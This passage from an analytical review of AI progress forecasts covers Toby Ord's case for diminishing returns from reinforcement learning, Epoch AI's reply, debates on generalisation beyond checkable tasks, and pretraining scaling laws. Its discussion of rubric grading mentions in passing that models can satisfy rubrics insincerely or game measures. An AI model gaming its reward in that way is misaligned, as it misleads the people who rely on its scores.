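| Convert one GPT generation, about 100 times more pretraining, into thinking | 1,000 times more thinking | Older estimates of the exchange rate hold for reasoning models |
| Convert that into reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times more | The slope on a mathematics exam applies to the broad gains that pretraining brought, over six orders of magnitude |

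The exchange rate in the third row comes from a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and from work that Epoch AI published in 2023. Both predate reasoning models, and the rate is not settled. A passage that Todd quotes from the Epoch AI work equates the same hundredfold increase in training with 100,000 times more thinking. Squaring that figure would raise Ord's million to ten billion. A steeper slope for reinforcement learning would lower the million just as sharply. The million is therefore good evidence that a GPT-sized jump from reinforcement learning alone would take a very large increase in compute, if the early slope holds, though it is a poor estimate of how large.

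Another reason Ord expects a poor rate of return is that reinforcement learning gives a model little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, whereas in RLVR it may write 10,000 tokens and then receive at most one bit of information, which is whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. This estimate doesn't measure how useful the information is, and a single bit about whether a long proof works may be worth more than a great many bits about which word comes next in a recipe.

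### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

If the returns are so poor, why was reinforcement learning such a good investment? The reason is that it started as a tiny part of the bill. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute, and a developer repeatedly increases reinforcement learning tenfold:

| Reinforcement learning (units) | Total training compute (units) | Total multiplied by |
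|---|---|---|
| 1 → 10 | 101 → 110 | 1.09 |
| 10 → 100 | 110 → 200 | 1.8 |
| 100 → 1,000 | 200 → 1,100 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 → 10,000 | 1,100 → 10,100 | 9.2 |

Under Ord's rule, each row represents the same improvement, equal to the gain from about three times as much thinking. The first row is his illustration of the step from o1 to o3, where 9% more training compute gives results that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens for every user question. In the third row, reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pretraining, and the same improvement multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

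The real cost may be higher still. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that developers get 15–35% of their chips' theoretical speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, one FLOP of reinforcement learning costs twice as much as one of pretraining. The cost multiple in the third row would then be 7. But the same analysis finds that the final training run is a minority of a company's spending on research compute. If that share were 30%, and the cost of experiments stayed the same, a final run 5.5 times as expensive would make the whole research budget only 2.35 times as large.

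Ord cites a chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as evidence that the stage when reinforcement learning took little compute relative to pretraining was ending. xAI showed the chart in its launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025, and the compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning looked about equal. This is thin evidence, and it covers only one company. In late 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached equality but were probably not far off.

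Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 specialised chips in one data centre. Ord calculated that using reinforcement learning to achieve an improvement as large as the one between successive GPT generations would mean replacing each of those chips with five data centres of the same size, then using five years of the world's electricity production to train the model.

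Between the essay and the paper, Ord became slightly less pessimistic. In October he allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability after GPT-5, from increasing reinforcement learning another tenfold. In November he wrote of a jump or two, from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. After that he expects longer thinking to be the main way left to turn extra compute into better results. He regards it as a poor substitute, because it gives the model more time without making it more intelligent, and someone has to pay for it with each use. (He also argues that longer thinking already accounts for most of the gains from reasoning models, which is a separate claim.)

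### Reinforcement learning catches up with total compute

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, had already given a different reason in May 2025 to expect a slowdown, one that applies even if reinforcement learning has excellent returns. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1 and released o3 only four months later. That pace amounts to a thousandfold increase a year. Once reinforcement learning uses most of a developer's chips, its compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, which he put at about fourfold a year.

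To estimate when that would happen, he had to guess how much compute o1 and o3 had used, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. The best clue was DeepSeek's R1, which had benchmark scores close to o1's. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $1 million and equaled 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used around 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10^20. Both models had first learned from worked solutions by other reasoning models, so he doubted that they were much help in estimating o1's compute.

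The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times R1's figure. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. Josh You concluded that it would probably converge with total training compute by 2026, and that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

If growth in reinforcement learning compute slows from a thousandfold a year to fourfold, the yearly increase falls from three orders of magnitude to 0.6. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, the yearly gain from adding that compute also falls by about 80%, however steep the slope. On the slope in the o3 chart, it would drop from about 46 points a year to 9. This calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms and in the problems used for training, which Josh You thought might turn out to have caused most of the progress so far.

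Evidence from 2026 supports what he said about compute. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trained its new model with 20 times more reinforcement learning than the previous one, on the same base model. The training done after pretraining used more compute than pretraining itself. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that additional training and reinforcement learning together took 85% of the compute. Cursor is an imperfect guide to the largest developers, because it built Composer 2.5 on an openly available base model, but its figures fit the majority share that 80,000 Hours reports. The data company Scale AI saw the same shift. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), its head of product for reinforcement learning says that more than half of its training work involved the method, up from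 probably less than a quarter six months before.

Further growth in reinforcement learning now depends mostly on the total supply of compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading developers can outpace that growth for a while by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and the other best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

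The slowdown that You thought possible had not appeared by September 2026. The best ECI score rose by 16 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If 5 points still correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, the horizon doubled about three times, or once every four months, which is close to the pace Greenblatt estimated for 2025. This doesn't refute You, who said only that progress might slow. Developers were also improving their base models again in 2026, which could have offset slower growth in reinforcement learning. The leading developers may also have reached equality too recently for the effects to show.

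### Epoch AI's reply to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is the most detailed reply to Ord. Epoch AI concedes that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often seems a more efficient use of compute than more reinforcement learning. It also concedes that models need long outputs to carry out the harder tasks that reinforcement learning makes possible, and that the cost of those outputs recurs with every use. It disagrees with Ord about how reliable the slopes are and how long the extra cost lasts.

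It objects that Ord reads the slopes from a small number of points, on charts from which OpenAI removed the numbers along the compute axis. Ord's November paper partly answers this by reproducing a labelled version, which confirms that each chart covers two orders of magnitude of compute. But the labels are relative, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many FLOP the first point represents or what else changed between points.

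Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one controlled study, a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the widespread method that scores each attempt against the others in its group. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the result may not carry over. Because the slope determines an exponent, however, even a modest improvement makes an enormous difference to Ord's figures:

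| Slope for thinking ÷ slope for reinforcement learning | RL increase that matches 100× thinking | RL increase that matches one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Ord's reading) | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |
| 1.5 | 1,000× | about 32,000× |
| 1 | 100× | 1,000× |

OpenAI also had little reason to use compute efficiently in its first reasoning models, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI thinks algorithms have probably improved considerably since then, largely through better and more varied training problems. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because no leading developer has published a more recent curve that would show it.

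Epoch AI's other main point is that even if a new capability is expensive at first, its price falls quickly. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same level with about 5 million at its low setting. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

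Epoch AI estimates that, across different tasks, the cost of getting AI to do a given task falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range in a large dataset of what it cost to run models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks. Costs fall as developers distil large models into smaller ones and train models to reason more concisely, and as chips and the software that runs models on them become more efficient. A task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate, or $2,000 at the slower one.

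Epoch AI cautions that models may need to be a certain minimum size to be good general agents, and that heavily distilled models seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar work. It adds that the measured fall in price may be larger than the real one, because distilled models do especially well on benchmarks.

The falling price answers part of Ord's worry, because users won't have to go on paying the initial price for a capability and developers have more money left for longer thinking at the frontier. But a developer that has to spend ten times as much for each new advance can still run into a limit, even as earlier advances become cheap. *The Price of Progress* also reports that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. Epoch AI's point about the slope therefore matters more than its point about prices for forecasting when an AI system will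 first reach AGI, though prices may matter more for forecasting when AI will do a large part of the economy's work.

### Ord's forecast, and how to test it

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026, Ord forecast perhaps a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it equalled pretraining, and roughly tenfold again after that, because OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford a training run of that size. Overall, he expected the boost from adding compute, which he considers responsible for much of AI progress since 2020, to become about half as strong. He did not give a date for AGI with this forecast.

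He also suggested that developers divide their compute into perhaps 3 parts pretraining, 2 parts thinking and 1 part reinforcement learning. If each method's gain grows with the logarithm of its compute, and the gains add up, the best division gives each method a share proportional to its slope, meaning its gain per order of magnitude of compute. He estimated that two orders of magnitude of pretraining give the same gain as three of thinking or six of reinforcement learning, so the slopes are also in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

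This gives reinforcement learning a quarter of the compute used for training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested small models and found that the best share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. The leading developers train far larger models, and by late 2026 they were using more than half of their training compute for reinforcement learning. Ord expected pretraining's share to decline as high-quality text ran out. If that doesn't fully explain the difference, developers are either giving reinforcement learning too much compute or getting better returns from it than the early charts suggest.

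The most direct test of Ord's argument about reinforcement learning would be a new training curve from a leading developer, with a labelled compute axis and results on several kinds of task. A slope like the one in the o1 chart would support his argument. If the slope were twice as steep, most of the argument would fail.

Without such a curve, forecasters have to look at the pace of progress. The ECI rose about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If it rose only 7 or 8 points a year in 2027 and 2028 while compute kept growing at its recent rate, that would roughly match Ord's prediction. Another two years at 15 points a year would count against his prediction, unless developers had found a new way to use compute. Ord explicitly allows for that, which is reasonable but makes his forecast harder to refute.

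METR's time horizon is a less suitable test on its own. Ord warned that it might keep rising just because evaluators spend more on each task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this by limiting how much a model could spend. Even with a limit of one thirty-second of what a human would cost, horizons doubled about every three months. That counts against the idea that higher spending per task drove the trend. Horizons measured under the same limit in 2027 would be a fairer test of Ord's forecast.

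Progress could also slow in 2027 for reasons unrelated to returns. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, because of the risks of developing and testing more capable models. Longer pauses would slow the ECI's growth, but that slowdown would not be evidence about the slope.

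Automated research could hide diminishing returns. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he too expects very rapid progress. If Christiano is right, Ord could be right about reinforcement learning's returns per unit of compute but wrong about 2027.

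## The case that the skills stay confined to checkable tasks

Even if reinforcement learning keeps producing gains for longer than Ord expects, those gains may come mostly in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the work. AI systems would then become extraordinarily good at those subjects while most jobs still needed people. Todd thinks this may be the best objection to his forecast.

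People who expect the skills to stay confined to checkable tasks give four reasons. Training by trial and error needs a quick and reliable check, which most valuable work lacks. A long task that ends in a single verdict teaches a model very little for the compute it uses. Jobs depend on skills that people pick up through experience, and current models mostly can't learn that way. If a person still has to do part of a job, that part limits how much faster the whole job can get. Much of this case comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In November 2026 he gave up the conclusion but kept most of the premises.

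### Work that a program can check and repeat

A program can mark the restaurant-bill problem by comparing the model's answer with $31.50, but it can't mark a lawyer's closing speech. The verdict may come weeks later and also depends on the witnesses and the jury.

Patel argues that a reliable check isn't even enough. In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he asked why models had improved so slowly at operating a computer, since a program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop. He thinks a skill also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can practise the same task from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with a feature missing, see which ones succeed, and start again. It can't send a thousand agents through the same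 checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. (Patel mentions other causes too, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.)

Developers get around this by building imitations of Gmail, Slack and other applications. That takes a lot of labour now, but Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can write faithful copies. No such copy exists for starting a business or running for office. Each attempt takes months or years, and nobody can rerun an election many times to find out which decision led to the win.

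One reply is to have a second model grade the work, as 80,000 Hours proposes for strategy and writing, since judging work is often easier than producing it. To make the grading more consistent, an expert can write a list of criteria, called a rubric. Suppose the task is to write to a customer whose sofa arrived with a torn cushion. The rubric might require an apology, an offer of a refund or replacement, a date, and no suggestion that the customer caused the damage. The grading model marks each item as met or unmet. A message that meets three of the four scores 0.75, and training makes the model more likely to produce it than a message that scored 0.5.

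Grading with rubrics extends reinforcement learning to work that has no single right answer, but the reward is only as good as the rubric. A reply can meet all four criteria and still sound insincere, and training would not discourage it. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, each skill also takes at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. And a rubric can only assess what is on the page. It can be used to reward a business plan for considering competitors, but not to test whether the business would have survived them.

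The other reply is that developers don't need a check for every skill, because habits learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. A model that has learned to break a proof into steps and go back when one fails may do the same with a marketing plan. Patel describes this as the main research bet at the leading developers, that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general problem solver. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

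It is unclear how far reinforcement learning generalises beyond checkable tasks. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from August 2026, says that great effort to make it do so has not yet produced large gains. It describes models whose judgement is worse than an intern's in many areas of software engineering. Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to handle long ones. Patel asks why skills should carry over from office exercises to building a company if they don't fully carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about the length of text a model handles. Wiblin lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

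### One bit for ten thousand tokens

Ord expects narrow gains because reinforcement learning gives a model so little information, by his estimate less than a ten-thousandth as much per FLOP as pretraining. He derives this figure in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), roughly as follows:

1. GPT-3 used about 50,000 different tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. It takes about 16 bits to specify one of them, so a token of text can teach a model at most 16 bits.
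2. Some tokens are much more common than others, which brings the figure down to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining the model can also guess a good deal from the preceding text, so each token holds only about 3 bits of news.
3. DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME exam, and a later version about 23,000. If the model then learns only whether its answer was right, it gets at most 1 bit for more than 10,000 tokens.
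4. Longer tasks are worse. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half. That gives at most 1 bit per million tokens.

Dividing 3 bits by these figures makes pretraining 30,000 to 3 million times as informative per token. Ord gives a more cautious range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. To check the 3-bit figure, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. The model could therefore store about 3 bits per token, which is consistent with his figure but doesn't prove that it learned that much.

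One bit is also the most that a verdict can convey, and Patel points out in a Dwarkesh Podcast essay that it usually conveys less. If a model almost always fails, another failure tells it almost nothing. With a probability p of success, a right-or-wrong verdict gives on average –p log₂ p – (1 – p) log₂(1 – p) bits, whereas seeing the correct answer gives –log₂ p. The difference is large when the model is weak:

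| Chance that the model is right | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Bits from a right-or-wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |

Developers can therefore get far more out of reinforcement learning by choosing problems the model solves about half the time and moving to harder ones as it improves. A better base model helps for the same reason.

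Ord's best guess is that, because reinforcement learning provides so little information, it can build great depth in whatever the developer trains on but adds little skill elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing programs as a precedent. The company hoped that its Atari system would use what it had learned from one game to play another, but training on one usually made it worse at the next. Pretraining gave models broader abilities, because a model that developers wanted for programming was also trained on text about fashion and Ming dynasty politics. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised the people who released them. Ord expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning, so a higher score on a benchmark that developers trained for will be weaker evidence of ability at other tasks.

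A few bits could in principle teach a model a very general habit, such as checking its work, so the number of bits doesn't by itself show that the skills stay confined to checkable tasks. Patel suggests that they might not teach such habits because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. The model often tries quick tricks that suit one type of problem, but rarely steps back to consider the whole situation. Training therefore rewards the tricks, which become more common, and the more general habit fades. He thinks this may be why models that win programming contests also leave obvious bugs in large projects.

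Both men accept that these few bits may be unusually valuable. For example, written solutions tend to leave out false starts, so a model has to make its own mistakes to learn how to recover from them. Partial credit also helps, because a rubric with four yes-or-no items could convey up to 4 bits instead of 1, though that is still very little for 10,000 tokens.

The argument also gives less support to Ord's claim about diminishing returns than it may seem to. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more compute per bit at every scale, its line on a logarithmic chart would sit four orders of magnitude further to the right but have the same slope. The slope gets shallower only if information per FLOP keeps falling as training grows, for example because the model's attempts keep getting longer.

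### Learning on the job

Patel said in June 2025 that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He rated their work tidying transcripts and picking out clips five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they never got better. A human editor notices what the audience likes and improves over six months. A model could pick up his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

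He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. No instructions, however good, would let a beginner play Charlie Parker. Summaries have the same weakness. After Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code summarized a long session, it would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

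Patel took this further in a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed what makes people valuable. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, her next task will be different, and building a training program for each wouldn't be worthwhile. He also saw a contradiction in short timelines that rely on reinforcement learning. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, developers shouldn't need to pay to teach them Excel in advance, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. By AGI he meant a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

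The contradiction is weaker than it sounds, because teaching a common skill once may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel concedes this for tools such as web browsers. His argument is strongest for skills that matter in only one company.

Models also need far more data than people do. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times more. Larger models alone wouldn't close the gap, because under a standard scaling law even unlimited parameters would cut the data needed for the same performance only about tenfold.

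Developers can reply that they can afford this waste because they pay for training only once. They can teach a model the common parts of accounting or software engineering very inefficiently and still make a profit. Greenblatt, replying to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, also doubts that human learning is so different. He thinks people mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each experience, but he sees both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. He adds that in software engineering, AI agents usually failed for other reasons, such as confusion.

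Longer contexts might reduce the problem without solving it. If a new employee becomes useful after six months, a developer could try to fit six months of experience into the model's context. That is roughly 1,000 working hours, or about two million words at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour. Companies already do a simple version of this by storing notes in text files and giving the agent the relevant ones. Patel objects that the store keeps growing, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. What one copy learns also never reaches the underlying model. Neither objection shows that a very long context would be insufficient for most jobs.

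People can agree that AI lacks this ability and still expect AGI soon. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis named continuous learning as an unsolved problem in April 2026. By October, he expected AGI to arrive in 2028 or 2029. The article equates AGI with human-level AI. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo gave the same odds for this happening by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research needed to achieve it.

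### The part of the job that stays slow

In Todd's example, a software engineer who does the coding half of the job ten times faster gets only about 1.8 times as much done. A 40-hour job still takes 22 hours, because the engineer spends 20 of them finding out what users want, agreeing on plans and deciding whether the result is good enough. Even if coding took no time, the engineer would get only twice as much done.

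In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 – f) + f/s). The remaining share makes an enormous difference:

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Output if that share is 10× faster | Output if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× |
| 100% | 10× | no limit |

This is why counting code can mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If half their work had stayed as slow as before, they couldn't be finishing eight times as many projects. Either each project now involves more code, or AI has also sped up much of the other work, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, told Patel that a model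 can write far more code than a person without making anyone a hundred times more productive, because its weaker judgement holds the work back.

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself.

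The limit can rise, however. Schulman notes that each new model catches up with people in some of the areas where the last one was weak. Going from 80% to 95% in the table raises the maximum gain from 5 to 20 times, so a long period of modest productivity growth could end abruptly. The bottleneck argument is a good reason not to infer an economic transformation from coding speed, but it doesn't help much in predicting when AI will be able to do the remaining work.

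### Where the sceptics stand in late 2026

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta that year that scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI. A July 2026 Transformer article, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, still counted both men among the sceptics, but it relied on statements from 2025.

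Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, changed his mind about coding agents. In October 2025 he called their work "slop" and said AGI was a decade away. By 26 December he was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He joined Anthropic in May to use its Claude models to speed up pretraining research, according to *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026). More recently, he said that AI can now do in weeks some work that would have taken leading professionals years, but that most professionals still see only a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He did not give a new date for AGI in these later statements.

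Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, told Patel in November 2026 that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo concerns automated AI research. He doubts that AI could keep accelerating its own development for long with a fixed supply of chips and data. But he expects progress to extend beyond mathematics and code. He predicts that 2027 will bring AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

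Patel changed his mind the most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). He still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything and that poor learning limits their usefulness. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

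Patel now believes that an AI with only narrow skills could discover how to build AGI if AI research is one of those skills. In December 2025 he had found this very implausible for an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn, but progress in mathematics changed his view. In a recent essay that Patel quotes, Ord sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics, even as it begins to automate proof. Patel replies that AI companies need new theories much less than mathematicians do. They mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and they can measure that by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A better training method also tends to help with many tasks, as the transformer did after it began as a way to improve translation.

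Cindy Wu, one of the readers who objected, answered that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game and producing the data to go with them. Patel points to his study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and machine-written text, which AI researchers can produce without knowing any other field. But that result concerns pretraining, and the experts who write examples and rubrics, hundreds of them for each skill by Patel's own account, mostly supply the later stages of training.

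## Whether training compute can keep growing

Todd expects developers to keep increasing training compute until at least 2028, and Ord's forecast also assumes that they will add more for a while. The benefit depends on how much models still improve with bigger pretraining runs, and developers will need enough chip factories, power stations and money to keep going.

### The pretraining scaling laws

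Scaling laws for pretraining describe a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that gave "sauce" a probability of 5% in the recipe has a loss of –ln 0.05 = 3.0 on that token. At 50%, the loss would be 0.7.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the amount of compute, as long as the other factors aren't holding the model back:

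| Limiting factor | Formula | Effect of ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | loss ∝ N^–0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Training tokens (D) | loss ∝ D^–0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Compute (C), divided in the best way | loss ∝ C^–0.050 | 11% lower loss |

The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, so many people at OpenAI and elsewhere became confident that larger models would work.

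Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. With 100 times more compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model about 29 times larger and used only 3.5 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of ten each. They tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which used the same compute as the earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It had about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, which became a rule of thumb. Their formula for the loss also has a floor:

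loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. E remains however large both become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original study's data and found its published confidence intervals implausibly narrow, but this did not overturn the rule of scaling model size and data equally.

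Scaling laws are patterns in measurements, and their exponents can change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends using a scaling law as a local model of the range researchers have tested.

### A million times more compute for half the error

With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times more compute. Ord makes this point in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). On the compute chart from 2020, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10^–7 to 10^–1 in the chart's units. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers have already increased compute a millionfold. A second halving would take another millionfold increase, and a third is probably out of reach. Better algorithms don't change this pattern as he describes it. If they make training three times as efficient,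 every point on the line needs a third of the compute, but the next halving still takes a million times more than the last.

Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. The 2020 formula implies that this lowers the loss by only 19%. Yet such small reductions in loss came with large gains in ability. GPT-4 scored higher than most high-school students on university entrance exams, which was far beyond GPT-2, two generations earlier.

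A model can learn a skill while its loss hardly changes, partly because the loss is an average over tokens, most of which are easy. Suppose one token in 200 is the result of a calculation, and a model learns arithmetic, raising the probability it gives the correct result from 1% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 4.5 / 200, or about 0.02.

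Small reductions in loss also compound over a long text. If the loss on a 100-token passage falls by 0.1 per token, the passage becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times more probable. A small percentage reduction can also be a large share of the possible improvement. If the loss is 2.0 and no model could get below 1.7 (both figures are invented), a fall to 1.85 cuts the loss by only 7.5% but achieves half the possible reduction.

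The scaling laws can't be used to predict which ability will appear at which loss. Ord accepts that a model's practical and financial value may grow much faster than its loss falls. He thinks this explains why people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei found the laws so exciting, since there was plenty of room to increase spending and the possible reward was a large share of all human labour. That reasoning holds only while spending still has room to grow.

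### Did pretraining stall?

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, convinced many observers that pretraining had stopped paying off. It was a huge model. OpenAI had to spread the training over several clusters of chips, and Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, lists its prices at 15 times those of GPT-4o for input and 10 times for output. Epoch AI's Josh You believes that OpenAI nevertheless found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, as he told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

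GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment, but it isn't clear that the scaling law failed. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares GPT-4.5 with a trend drawn from Meta's eight Llama 3 language models. These range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta released them within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its benchmark scores were on or above the trend for an increase of that size. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4.5, which also benefited from about two years of better methods. Still, it suggests that extra pretraining improved the model roughly as much as it had improved earlier ones. OpenAI's problem was that reinforcement learning had become a much cheaper way to improve a model at coding and mathematics.

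GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the reason with rough figures. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train afterwards, the new reasoning methods could use the same $2 million to make a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain match GPT-4.5's overall performance. OpenAI could then beat GPT-4.5 for about a tenth of what GPT-4.5's final training run cost.

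OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this was because the company lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Many other leading models of the period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, also used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

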